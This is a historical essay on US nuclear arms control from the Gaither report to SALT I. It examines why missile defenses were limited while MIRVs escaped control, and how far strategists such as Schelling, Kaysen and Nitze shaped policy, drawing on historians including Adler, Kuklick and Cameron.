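Kissinger and Nixon were still settling the Interim Agreement when they reached Moscow in May 1972, while most of the delegation waited in Helsinki. Kissinger finally told Smith to come and bring Nitze. A marine guard at the US embassy put Nitze in a headlock, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, and Nitze arrived after the signing ceremony had ended. The experts had supplied the options and most of the detailed treaty language, but they had little influence over the final figures for offensive missiles.

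### The limits and how satellites checked them

The two agreements set the following limits. For submarine missiles, each country could go above its starting number only by retiring older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense sites | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
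| Most submarine missile launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The larger Soviet totals were hard to defend in public. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that MIRVs gave the American missiles about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. This advantage would disappear once the Soviet Union had its own MIRVs.

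Officials expected attacks on the ABM Treaty too. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, predicted that critics would call the defense of American missiles and the permitted defense of Washington useless. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Perle, 1987* (1987), Perle, who worked for Senator Henry Jackson, recalled that Jackson thought SALT had limited the wrong things because it counted launchers but did little to control what each side put in them. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2 in August 1972. Congress approved the Interim Agreement the next month, with Jackson's amendment that no future treaty should set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

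The agreements limited launchers largely because satellites could see them. Digging a silo takes many months and leaves a large, distinctive hole. Submarines take even longer, and only a few shipyards can build them. Satellites that photograph these places repeatedly can provide an accurate count even if clouds block the view on some days. They cannot show how many missiles are in a warehouse or how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

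Missile defenses needed more complicated rules. Interceptors are small, but the radars that guide them are huge and take years to build, so the ABM Treaty restricted radars as well. American analysts also worried that the Soviet Union might secretly turn the anti-aircraft missiles of its Tallinn system into missile defenses. The treaty forbade this. It also forbade testing anti-aircraft missiles against long-range missile warheads, because the other side had a good chance of observing such tests with radar and other sensors.

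A complete ban would have been easier to check, since any test would have broken it. Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. The treaty also set up a joint commission to discuss suspicious events, much like one Rusk had suggested in August 1968. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs and the CIA had doubted that the United States could rely on its own intelligence to check an agreement. Designing limits around what satellites could count was one of the experts' most useful contributions, although this also made warheads easy to leave out.

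### Why MIRVs escaped control

The United States and the Soviet Union had to agree on a MIRV ban before flight testing ended if they wanted to verify it without inspectors. During a flight test, radar can detect several warheads separating from one missile and heading for different targets. Once testing is finished, a country can put MIRVs into existing silos, where satellites cannot distinguish them from single warheads. American tests ran from August 1968 to the summer of 1970, so the two governments had about two years to reach an agreement.

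Johnson had approved the MIRV program in January 1965, partly to get through Soviet missile defenses and partly because it was a cheap way to add warheads. The program also fitted McNamara's limit of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which did not restrict the number of warheads on them. Nitze later told Nixon that when officials agreed to that limit, they had planned to put MIRVs on the missiles.

The warnings about MIRVs came early enough to act on. In January 1967, Garthoff and two State Department colleagues proposed a ban on testing new kinds of missiles, which would have stopped MIRVs before their first flight. In the spring of 1969, Smith proposed "Stop Where We Are," a plan to freeze missile launchers and ban both MIRVs and missile defenses. He argued that MIRVs would be unnecessary if the Soviet Union stopped building defenses, and that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would only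 "divert the arms race into the permitted channels." By June 1969, the United States had flown only seven MIRV tests on Minuteman missiles, with 21 more planned for the following year.

Others supported Smith. Senator Edward Brooke asked Nixon to propose a pause in testing, and two members of Kissinger's own staff came to favor Smith's plan. In 1970 Paul Doty, Garwin and other scientists advising Kissinger recommended a complete ban on missile defenses. They and a committee led by John McCloy, who had helped create ACDA, thought American intelligence could check bans on both weapons without inspections.

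Opponents of a MIRV ban had some serious arguments. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, General Allison said that the Joint Chiefs considered it neither feasible nor desirable to control technology in this way. The Pentagon feared that if the Soviet Union secretly upgraded its anti-aircraft missiles, the United States would need MIRVs to overcome them. Nitze was willing to consider a ban in 1969 but opposed one by March 1970. He thought that without MIRVs, the larger Soviet missiles would give Moscow an advantage of up to three to one in the weight of weapons they could carry. He also learned from a Soviet negotiator that technicians could replace MIRVs with single warheads shortly before inspectors arrived.

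The inspection problem was real, but it was another reason to stop the tests while they were still visible. The argument about missile size was weaker, because larger missiles could also carry more MIRVs, which Nitze himself expected the Soviet Union to develop. The American advantage would last only if the Soviet Union stayed behind in technology, and ACDA's estimate of 3,200 warheads indicated what would happen if it caught up.

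Under pressure from Congress, the Nixon administration finally proposed a MIRV ban in April 1970. The Soviet Union made an offer of its own.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on site | Required | None |

Each offer protected the country that made it. The United States had almost finished its tests, so it could stop testing and keep producing MIRVs for possible use later. The Soviet Union had not started testing, and under its own proposal it could have continued its research until it caught up. Kieninger argues that Kissinger added the inspections and allowed production to make sure Moscow would refuse. McCloy complained to Nixon that this approach "almost insures a new round of arms competition."

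Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a better offer. Its negotiators did not raise MIRVs at the first session, and Kieninger's evidence about the decision comes from American sources. Garthoff told the National Security Archive that a ban was still barely possible when SALT began, and blamed much of the failure on the year lost after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. But Nixon also chose not to use the time that remained. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which he really wanted "to hold the line."

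The ABM Treaty removed the main military reason for MIRVs, because neither country could now build a large defense for them to penetrate. The United States kept deploying them. In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States would keep its own. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that it embarrassed him. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and deploying them the following year.

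### Ideas, Congress and American advantage

The case for crediting the experts starts with the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defenses. A government trying to save money could cancel a defense without giving up its right to build one. Promising to stay vulnerable makes sense mainly to people who believe that defenses encourage the other side to build more missiles. American scientists had made this argument at Pugwash, McNamara had repeated it to Kosygin, and ACDA had put it into draft proposals before Nixon took office. This history fits Emanuel Adler's view that the expert community gave the government its basis for negotiation.

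Maurer explains differently why the Nixon administration agreed to the ABM Treaty. Laird and Packard believed that American electronics and computers would eventually produce a much better missile defense than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted all 12 Safeguard sites until the Senate fight convinced them that Congress would pay for only two. They then supported a strict treaty because it would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress had imposed on the United States. When senators seemed willing to fund more sites in 1970, Laird and Packard tried to loosen the limits again.

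According to its library summary, Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) extends this argument to SALT as a whole, claiming that American leaders used the talks partly to steer competition toward weapons in which the United States had an advantage. Kissinger's statement to Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best" supports this claim. People who expected the United States to win a later race in missile defense got an ABM Treaty that allowed research and let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were in danger. The United States withdrew under that clause in 2002.

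Nixon cared more about politics than about either theory. He wanted an agreement before the 1972 election and hoped to use the talks to get Soviet help in Vietnam. He knew that voters were tired of the war and had little desire for a more expensive arms race. A few weeks before the Moscow summit, he told Kissinger that he couldn't care less about SALT. These motives explain why he wanted an agreement in 1972, but almost any agreement would have satisfied them.

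Comparing missile defenses with MIRVs helps separate the explanations. The experts made similar arguments against both and warned about both in time. Congress made missile defense hard to pursue, and its supporters could accept limits because they expected little money anyway. MIRVs were cheap, the United States was ahead, and Congress kept funding them despite its objections. The experts' ideas shaped the ABM Treaty once other people had their own reasons to want limits, but the experts could not stop a weapon that Nixon and the Pentagon thought would give the United States an advantage.

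## Errors and escalation that the experts contributed to

Several of the people who tried to limit nuclear weapons had earlier helped persuade the government that it needed more. Jerome Wiesner, William Foster and Paul Nitze all worked on the 1957 Gaither report, which warned of a Soviet missile lead that never appeared. In the 1960s, other members of the community worked on a first-strike plan against the Soviet Union and on the bombing of North Vietnam. Presidents and generals made the final decisions, and some generals wanted to go further than the experts did.

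### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In April 1957 the National Security Council asked for studies of fallout shelters and other ways to protect civilians. More than 90 people took part in one of these studies, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, gave the report its name. The panel also considered whether American forces could deter an attack. It reported on November 7, a month after Sputnik.

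The panel expected the Soviet Union to have a significant force of long-range missiles by 1959, when a surprise attack might destroy almost all the American bombers on the ground. It wanted bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, 600 long-range missiles instead of the planned 80, and fallout shelters for the whole population. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), which reprints the report, gives the cost as $44 billion over five years, on top of a defense budget of $38 billion a year.

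Putting bombers on alert made sense however many missiles the Soviet Union had, because Soviet bombers could already reach the American bases. The case for 600 missiles depended much more on the panel's forecast. The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but it projected the trends of the 1950s a decade ahead and concluded that Soviet military spending might reach twice the American level.

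In its foreword, the congressional committee complains that the panel entirely neglected arms control. This is a little unfair, since the panel ended its timetable of future dangers by stressing the "great importance" of trying to reach a dependable agreement. But the panel proposed no work on what such an agreement might contain.

Eisenhower rejected most of the program, but its main points reached the press, and Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing a "missile gap". American intelligence agencies also expected a large Soviet force. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists their 1960 forecasts. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the September estimate that replaced them.

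| Who made the estimate | Soviet long-range missiles on launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

Even the lowest of these figures for 1961 was probably too high. According to a later estimate in State Department records, the Soviet Union deployed its first long-range missile at only four launchers. The missile worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders waited for a smaller one while boasting about a force they did not have.

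Most of the error came from bad data. Analysts knew the Soviet Union could build these missiles, had few photographs of the places where it might put them, and assumed it would build a lot. In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence analysts reported that they could find only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam, but the CIA's forecast that year was 150 missiles. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, consistently gave the highest numbers, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Self-interest cannot fully explain the high forecasts, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecast was three times as high as the Army's and Navy's.

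### How many missiles were enough

By the fall of 1961, the Kennedy administration knew the United States was far ahead, but it kept planning a large buildup. McNamara originally proposed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 36 submarines with 16 missiles each. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Carl Kaysen recalls that he, Wiesner and others at the White House thought these figures were at least twice as high as they should have been, and would have bought 500 or 600 Minutemen and half to two-thirds of the submarines.

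They argued about this with Alain Enthoven at the Pentagon. The first weapons fired at a country destroy its biggest cities and later ones hit smaller places, so each additional weapon does less damage. Enthoven wanted to reach "the flat of the curve", where 10 percent more weapons might do only 1 percent more damage. Kaysen pointed out that the curve never becomes completely flat, so someone still had to choose where to stop. The calculation also could not show how much damage would deter Soviet leaders. Kaysen did not know whether threatening to kill 15 percent of the population would be enough or if it had to be 25 percent.

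Kaysen thought politics determined the size of the missile force. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and the Air Force was asking for perhaps as many as 10,000 missiles. In September 1961, the month the estimate of Soviet missiles fell, Air Force chief of staff Curtis LeMay called for more long-range nuclear forces. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, he said he was confident that Congress and the public would support a bigger budget. McNamara's analysts kept the total far below what the Air Force wanted, but they defended a number that other experts in the administration considered excessive.

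### Counterforce and the "no cities" speech

Counterforce, or aiming at weapons instead of cities, gave the Air Force a reason to keep asking for more weapons. William Kaufmann brought the idea from RAND to McNamara in early 1961. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, he had prepared for a four-hour meeting, but McNamara understood the argument within an hour and ordered a review of nuclear policy. Nitze, Henry Rowen and Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, worked on the drafts. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* records that the White House thought one draft did not adequately address the problems of counterforce.

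On June 9, 1962, McNamara made the doctrine public at the University of Michigan. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), he argued that if the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim to destroy Soviet military forces, not the Soviet people. It would hold other weapons in reserve to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities too.

Targeting missiles instead of cities might have saved millions of lives in a war that both governments could control. But it was alarming before a war, because a force built to destroy missiles on the ground is most useful for striking first, whatever McNamara intended.

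Counterforce also set no limit on how many missiles to buy, because every new Soviet missile was another target. Kaysen, who had picked bombing targets in Germany during the Second World War, thought the Air Force added a wide margin of safety at every step. If planners assume twice as many Soviet missiles as there are, aim twice as many warheads at each one as they need, and add 50 percent for air defenses, they will ask for six times as many warheads as the job requires.

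The speech caused an uproar, partly because people feared that the prospect of a limited nuclear war would make one more likely. McNamara soon emphasized assured destruction instead, which gave him grounds to refuse requests for more missiles. Planning for limited nuclear war continued, however.

### A first strike over Berlin

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a German peace treaty that would change the status of West Berlin, and he set a deadline of December. The few thousand Western troops in the city could not have defended it for long. If fighting there went badly, the next step in American plans was SIOP-62, the war plan for almost all American nuclear forces.

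Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, asked whether any president would be ready to carry out the US nuclear war plan. The full plan used 3,423 weapons and was expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, counting only deaths in the first three days. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. The plan attacked China whether or not China had entered the war.

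Kaysen and Rowen looked for a smaller attack that would destroy the Soviet forces able to reach the United States. They started with 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases where bombers would stop on the way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. The stopover bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62 points. Twenty-one pairs of these were close enough together for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. The attack needed 55 to allow for losing a quarter on the way. The bombers would fly in low and far apart to avoid radar and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes. Kaysen estimated that the first raid might kill between 500,000 and 1 million people.

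Kaysen acknowledged many of the risks. Some Soviet bombers might be in the air and some submarines at sea, and a few surviving weapons could kill 5 million to 13 million Americans if they hit the largest cities. But the plan depended on surprise, and he meant it for use after a major defeat in Europe, when Soviet crews would almost certainly be on alert. A military report later that month, which Burr (2001) cites in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, found that crews on alert could launch fueled missiles in 5 to 10 minutes. Kaysen also appears to have allowed only 25 aiming points for missiles that could hit Europe, although that September's intelligence estimate had already identified about 50 sites, with some 200 launch pads.

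Kennedy's military representative gave him a summary of the study, and Kennedy's questions went to the generals. Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, did not believe the Soviet Union had so few missiles, and recommended striking first if war became inevitable. Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended SIOP-62. Kennedy therefore still had no smaller alternative to that plan.

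The experts had not introduced the idea of striking first. The American Prospect (1994) reports that the military had been preparing plans for a preemptive attack since 1957 and briefed Kennedy on an assessment of them in July 1961. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the administration "strongly considered" a first strike over Berlin and that Moscow was right to be suspicious. Burr's documents support a weaker claim, that Kennedy briefly considered a first strike and was more interested in avoiding nuclear war, though Soviet leaders had no way of knowing this.

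Two colleagues, Theodore Sorensen and Marcus Raskin, objected to the study. Kaysen later told WGBH that he and Rowen never thought it would be a good idea to carry out the attack. He conceded that making a plan could be the first step toward using it, but replied that having a plan only for an enormous attack might make such an attack more likely. This is a reasonable defense of looking for alternatives, but a weaker defense of this plan, which gave a president a reason to think that starting a nuclear war might kill fewer than a million people. By 1986 Kaysen was no longer sure that a sensible small attack existed.

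### Graduated bombing in Vietnam

In his writing on limited war, Schelling treated violence as a form of bargaining, in which a country hurts its opponent and threatens worse until the opponent gives way. Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965, looked a lot like this. Johnson and McNamara chose targets from Washington and gradually added more, hoping that North Vietnam would stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

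The journalist Fred Kaplan blames Schelling directly, saying that Schelling played a "crucial role" in the strategy, in an article excerpted in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*. Schelling had recommended an old friend, John McNaughton, for a Pentagon job that he did not want himself. In 1964 McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing would send the right signal. By Kaplan's account, the two could not think of a demand that North Vietnam would meet, that the United States could verify, and that the North could not undo once the bombing stopped. Schelling advised that the bombing should last no more than a few weeks, but it lasted more than three and a half years.

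The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argues that such criticism misreads Schelling's work and exaggerates his part in the war. Kaplan's own account partly supports this view, since the government ignored the one piece of advice that Schelling gave. But Schelling's failure to find a workable demand was a good reason not to start bombing, and neither man seems to have pressed that point. Schelling remained a government consultant until 1970, when he and other Harvard scholars resigned over the invasion of Cambodia.

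Officials had other reasons to escalate gradually. Johnson wanted to avoid a war with the Soviet Union or with China, which had fought the United States in Korea. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, suggests that some officials were trying to repeat their success in the Cuban missile crisis. Basha i Novosejt and McNulty (2022), in *Tempered by war*, examine how military service affected McNaughton and two other officials who played key roles in the escalation. Schelling's theory probably made gradual bombing sound more scientific to people who already preferred it.

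The Cuban comparison was poor. In 1962 Khrushchev had to remove missiles that American planes could photograph, from a country that was not his own. North Vietnam's leaders were fighting to unify their country, and the United States could not easily tell whether they had stopped helping the insurgents. Bargaining through pain requires estimating how much pain the other side will accept, and the Americans guessed far too low. People outside the government could see this at the time. After hearing Schelling lecture in 1965, Janice Gross Stein, later a prominent political scientist, predicted that the bombing would fail.

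Clodfelter concludes in *Air Power and Limited War* that Rolling Thunder contributed little to Johnson's aims. During that campaign and the air campaigns of 1972, the United States dropped a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam (Clodfelter 2015). Schelling's defenders point out that the war could have been even worse. openDemocracy credits him with strengthening the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which the Eisenhower administration had often treated as ordinary weapons.

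### JASON's sensor barrier and its nuclear study

In the summer of 1966, members of JASON and a group of scientists from the Boston area studied the bombing of North Vietnam for McNamara. They found the bombing had no measurable effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. As an alternative, they proposed a barrier across the supply routes, including those through Laos. Aircraft would drop small mines, along with sensors that picked up the sounds and vibrations of people and trucks. Other aircraft would relay the signals to a control center, which would direct bombers to the spot. The scientists estimated the cost at about $800 million a year.

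Many of the scientists hoped that the barrier would replace the bombing of the North. Instead, the military kept bombing the North and built the sensor network in Laos, where it helped direct another bombing campaign. Supplies continued to reach the South. The scientists had judged Rolling Thunder correctly, but they also offered a new weapon, so the Pentagon could adopt the weapon while ignoring their criticism.

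In 1967 four JASON scientists, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied the consequences of using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, after hearing that some officials were talking about it. They calculated that replacing the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign would take about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year, because enemy troops were scattered and hidden under forest. American forces were concentrated at a few large bases and ports, so they would suffer far more if the Soviet Union or China gave the insurgents nuclear weapons in return. They left out moral arguments because they thought these would carry little weight with the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that the study changed a decision, and Johnson may never have seriously considered using the weapons. The study does show that the strategists' habit of asking how an opponent would respond could also support restraint.

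### False precision and moral distance

By the mid-1960s, critics were attacking the strategists' methods as well as their advice. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who had worked on game theory, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists calculated with probabilities and values that nobody could measure. He also thought that treating the Soviet Union only as an opponent in a game kept them from seeing how the two countries might cooperate. The political scientist Philip Green argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that the strategists' technical language hid political choices, such as how many deaths were acceptable. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, had studied the effects of bombing in the Second World War. He warned that calculations about a nuclear war, however exact they looked, were not based on experience.

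McNaughton described American aims in Vietnam with false precision. In March 1965, according to Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, he assigned 70 percent of the weight to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keeping the South out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to giving its people a better and freer life. The figures were a blunt statement of priorities, but they were not based on any measurement.

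Wohlstetter and Rowen's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* illustrates the criticism of moral distance. They asked whether deterrence was so easy that the United States needed to guarantee "only small damage" to Soviet cities, and gave 10 million dead as an example of such damage. They were questioning other people's confidence in this threat, and could hardly discuss it without numbers. But someone who describes 10 million deaths as small damage may find it easier to recommend a plan that kills half a million.

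Herman Kahn replied to complaints about coldness by asking whether people would prefer a warm, human mistake. Wohlstetter complained that scientists who criticized the strategists often presented their own political opinions as if physics supported them. Both had a point. SIOP-62, which military planners produced without much help from civilian strategists, was far more destructive than anything Kaysen proposed, and it would have been no less deadly if the numbers had been left out.

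The objection about rationality does not apply equally to all the experts. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that Schelling's best insights depend on recognizing the limits of game theory, and that nuclear rivals would almost certainly end up at war if governments behaved as the standard theory assumes. Schelling also ran war games to see how people behaved under pressure. One participant told WGBH that the players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons, even when the organizers tried to push them into it. In a game about an uprising in East Berlin, McNaughton played Kennedy and Kaysen played Khrushchev, and the two worked together to contain the crisis. Both were Harvard professors, however, so the game was weak evidence about how a real Soviet leader would act.

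### Data, models and sponsors

The effect of better information gives a rough idea of what caused each error. Once analysts had good evidence about Soviet launch sites, every agency cut its estimate, so poor data had been the main cause of the missile gap. American missile plans changed much less, which suggests that the Air Force and Kennedy's campaign promises shaped them more than the forecast did. The Berlin study used a fairly accurate count of Soviet long-range missiles. Its weaknesses were in the model, which assumed that an attack would achieve surprise in the middle of a crisis and depended on Soviet leaders responding with restraint.

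In Vietnam, the original mistake was also in the model, but it lasted because of politics. McNamara had JASON's findings on the bombing in 1966, but it continued for two more years. Officials who had staked their reputations on the war found it hard to admit it was failing.

Dependence on a sponsor could affect government officials as much as contractors. Hixson's *Article Review* discusses a study of McNaughton's secret diary that presents him as an opponent of the Vietnam War, which he was helping to run. *Chapter VIII* (2011), part of an online biography, describes him asking Morton Halperin what right the United States had to be in Vietnam, getting its own people killed and killing the Vietnamese. As he left the office, McNaughton told Halperin not to repeat any of it.

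## How long the expertise took to build and whether it caused the agreements

RAND began its work in 1946, 17 years before the test-ban treaty and 26 years before SALT I. The Cambridge summer study on arms control met in 1960, only 3 and 12 years before those agreements. The lead time, from starting work on a problem to using that work in a decision or agreement, therefore depends heavily on which start date is used. The lead time matters only if the experts helped bring the agreements about, which historians dispute.

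### Lead times

| Where the count starts | Years to the test-ban treaty (1963) | Years to SALT I (1972) |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's first work for the Air Force, 1946 | 17 | 26 |
| Geneva conferences on test detection and surprise attack, 1958 | 5 | 14 |
| Cambridge summer study, 1960 | 3 | 12 |
| American paper against missile defense at Pugwash, January 1964 | | 8 |
| American proposals close to the final terms, August 1962 and August 1968 | 1 | 4 |

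The 17-year figure is too long, because RAND spent most of its first decade on bombers and missiles and hardly considered treaties. The three-year figure is misleading because the people who met in Cambridge in 1960 did not originate the idea of exempting underground tests. In early 1959, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had already suggested it. The eight-year figure, from the Pugwash paper to the ABM Treaty, is more useful, since the paper's argument is the main reasoning behind the treaty. But Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann had already worked out that argument by January 1964. Most of the next eight years went to persuading officials in both countries, waiting for the Soviet Union to catch up in missiles, and negotiating.

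Training people was fairly quick. Albert Wohlstetter knew little about bomber bases when he took up the subject in 1951, and his team finished its main report three years later. Morton Halperin helped write one of the field's founding books within about a year of starting. Both had experienced colleagues to learn from, and Wohlstetter also had secret data.

The theory of arms control took about three years to develop, from the surprise attack conference to the books of 1961, or ten counting RAND's earlier work on bomber vulnerability. Even then it was unfinished, and Schelling had written in the fall of 1960 that the revolution in thinking about arms control was "barely started". Measurement could take longer than theory. Seismologists needed most of the 1960s to learn how to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and more theorists would not have sped that up much.

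Some of the experts took only months to get into office. Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* lists McGeorge Bundy, Henry Rowen, Carl Kaysen, the economist Walt Rostow and the lawyer Abram Chayes among the participants in a Harvard–MIT seminar in the fall of 1960, and all five went on to important positions under Kennedy. Agreements took longer. The test ban came two and a half years after Kennedy's inauguration, and SALT I came more than five years after Johnson first proposed talks to Kosygin.

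### A small sample of careers

| Person | Early work on nuclear policy | First government post in weapons policy or arms control | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond Garthoff | RAND, 1950 | State Department, 1961 | 11 |
| Henry Rowen | RAND, 1951 | Defense Department, 1961 | 10 |
| Morton Halperin | Harvard, 1960 | Defense Department, 1966 | 6 |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard–MIT seminar, 1960 or earlier | White House, 1961 | At least 1 |
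| John McNaughton | None known | Defense Department, 1961 | 0 |
| Albert Wohlstetter | RAND, 1951 | None | |
| Thomas Schelling | RAND, 1958 or earlier | None, though he was a consultant | |

Four of the five who took office did so in 1961, whether they had started in 1950 or had no known background in the subject. Kennedy's election explains that timing better than how long they needed to learn does. Rowen had helped write the bomber-basing report by 1954, so he probably spent much of his ten years before taking office already qualified and waiting for an administration that wanted him.

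Kaysen's career suggests that a capable newcomer could catch up quickly. He had been an intelligence economist during the Second World War, and Salzburg Global's *Famous Fellows* describes him as Kennedy's behind-the-scenes negotiator for the test ban. But Kaysen and McNaughton could consult people like Rowen, who had spent years on the details, and a government staffed entirely by newcomers might have done much worse.

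The table includes these seven people because historians remember them. It would be fairer to start with everyone who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in, say, 1955, and count how many ever influenced an agreement. The average wait would mean less in that sample, because many of them would never have held a relevant post.

### Adler's case for the experts

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler starts from the fact that no leader had experience of a war between nuclear powers. A general could test a belief about tanks against past battles, but nobody could do this for a nuclear exchange. Leaders' expectations therefore depended on theories and models so technical that specialists had to supply them. In Adler's account, leaders in Washington and then Moscow accepted the specialists' ideas, and the two countries put them into practice in the ABM Treaty.

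If this is right, the ideas should have come before the government wanted a treaty, and officials should have used them in private as well as in speeches. Both are true of missile defense. The scientists made their case at Pugwash almost three years before McNamara came out against a defense of American cities, and McNamara then made the same case to Kosygin in private. The Cambridge group may also have reached the president. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Kennedy called the *Daedalus* issue on arms control the "Bible" on the subject. However, the Academy has an interest in that account because it published the issue, and Kennedy's praise doesn't show that he followed the issue's advice.

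The historian Benjamin Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that strategists wanted to protect retaliatory weapons before they talked about strategic stability, and that they often used the theory of stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. RAND's history supports his first point. Four years before Schelling's paper on surprise attack, RAND's basing study recommended a force that could survive attack, and it did so for ordinary military reasons. This weakens any claim that the theory led the United States to build silos and missile submarines. It matters less for the ABM Treaty, because the Joint Chiefs wanted a missile defense and the theory was an argument against one.

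Disagreement among the experts is a bigger problem for Adler's argument. Wohlstetter campaigned for missile defense. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer writes that Donald Brennan, who edited the *Daedalus* issue, was one of several scholars who developed arguments for using arms control to limit Soviet military advantages. Maurer says these arguments influenced political science less than Schelling's did, but influenced American policy more. Adler can answer that he always described the community as a collection of factions. But if its members supported opposite policies, we can't tell which ideas prevailed from the fact that the government used experts.

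### Kuklick's case against them

The historian Bruce Kuklick thinks the experts mattered much less than they believed. *Blind Oracles* (Kuklick, 2007) follows foreign policy intellectuals from George Kennan, the diplomat who made the case for containing the Soviet Union, to Henry Kissinger. In *Presidents often lean on intellectuals for advice*, Kuklick writes that these intellectuals often produced ideas "designed to exculpate policymakers", or gave politicians fictions to explain their policies to the public. Kennan got his State Department job with an article whose views, by Kuklick's account, he barely believed.

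RAND in the 1950s is one of Kuklick's main examples. According to Origins' review of his book *Blind Oracles*, Eisenhower disliked abstract theory, and the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they helped justify a larger budget. The basing study is at least a partial exception because it changed Air Force plans, although it promised more striking power for the same money. Kuklick concludes that the defense intellectuals' knowledge was "no greater than the knowledge that decision makers in earlier times had."

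Nixon's conduct in 1972 fits Kuklick's argument well. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) recounts that after the Moscow summit, Nixon told Congress that the SALT agreements reduced fear "by reducing the causes of fear", which was close to Schelling's reasoning. But a few weeks before the summit, he had said privately that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn. He thought only American strength kept the whole world from becoming communist.

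But experts can contribute by supplying a justification, because an official who wants limits for political reasons still needs an argument that generals and senators can take seriously. Nixon needed votes in Congress, and McNamara used the idea of assured destruction to turn down requests for more missiles.

Kuklick's criticism is also stronger for political judgments than for technical advice. Much of his evidence concerns Vietnam and the Cuban missile crisis, where experts were judging how foreign leaders would behave and had no obvious advantage over an experienced politician. The ABM Treaty had to define the power and antenna size of permitted radars, which no earlier statesman knew how to do. Kuklick does not want governments to give up on experts, since that would "leave decisions to habit, authority, or chance."

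### Explanations from power and interest

Cameron accepts that strategists had a theory of arms control but doubts that it explains what governments did. He argues that the superpowers used agreements to protect their position in the world. In 1963 the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. The test ban made this much harder, because a signatory without them could no longer test them in the atmosphere. American and Soviet officials also reached an unwritten understanding. West Germany would have less reason to build a bomb if Moscow left West Berlin alone, and would endanger the city by trying to build one. The United States kept a large army in West Germany to reassure its people.

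Cameron explains SALT I similarly. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his efforts on Vietnam and China and needed a success, while Soviet leaders wanted to turn their new military strength into prestige. His best evidence is that the agreements left room for a race in accuracy and multiple warheads, which both governments had little reason to allow if they mainly wanted strategic stability. He thinks Washington kept improving its weapons partly to convince its allies that it would still defend them. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s, but on Cameron's reading, governments had never followed Schelling's plan closely.

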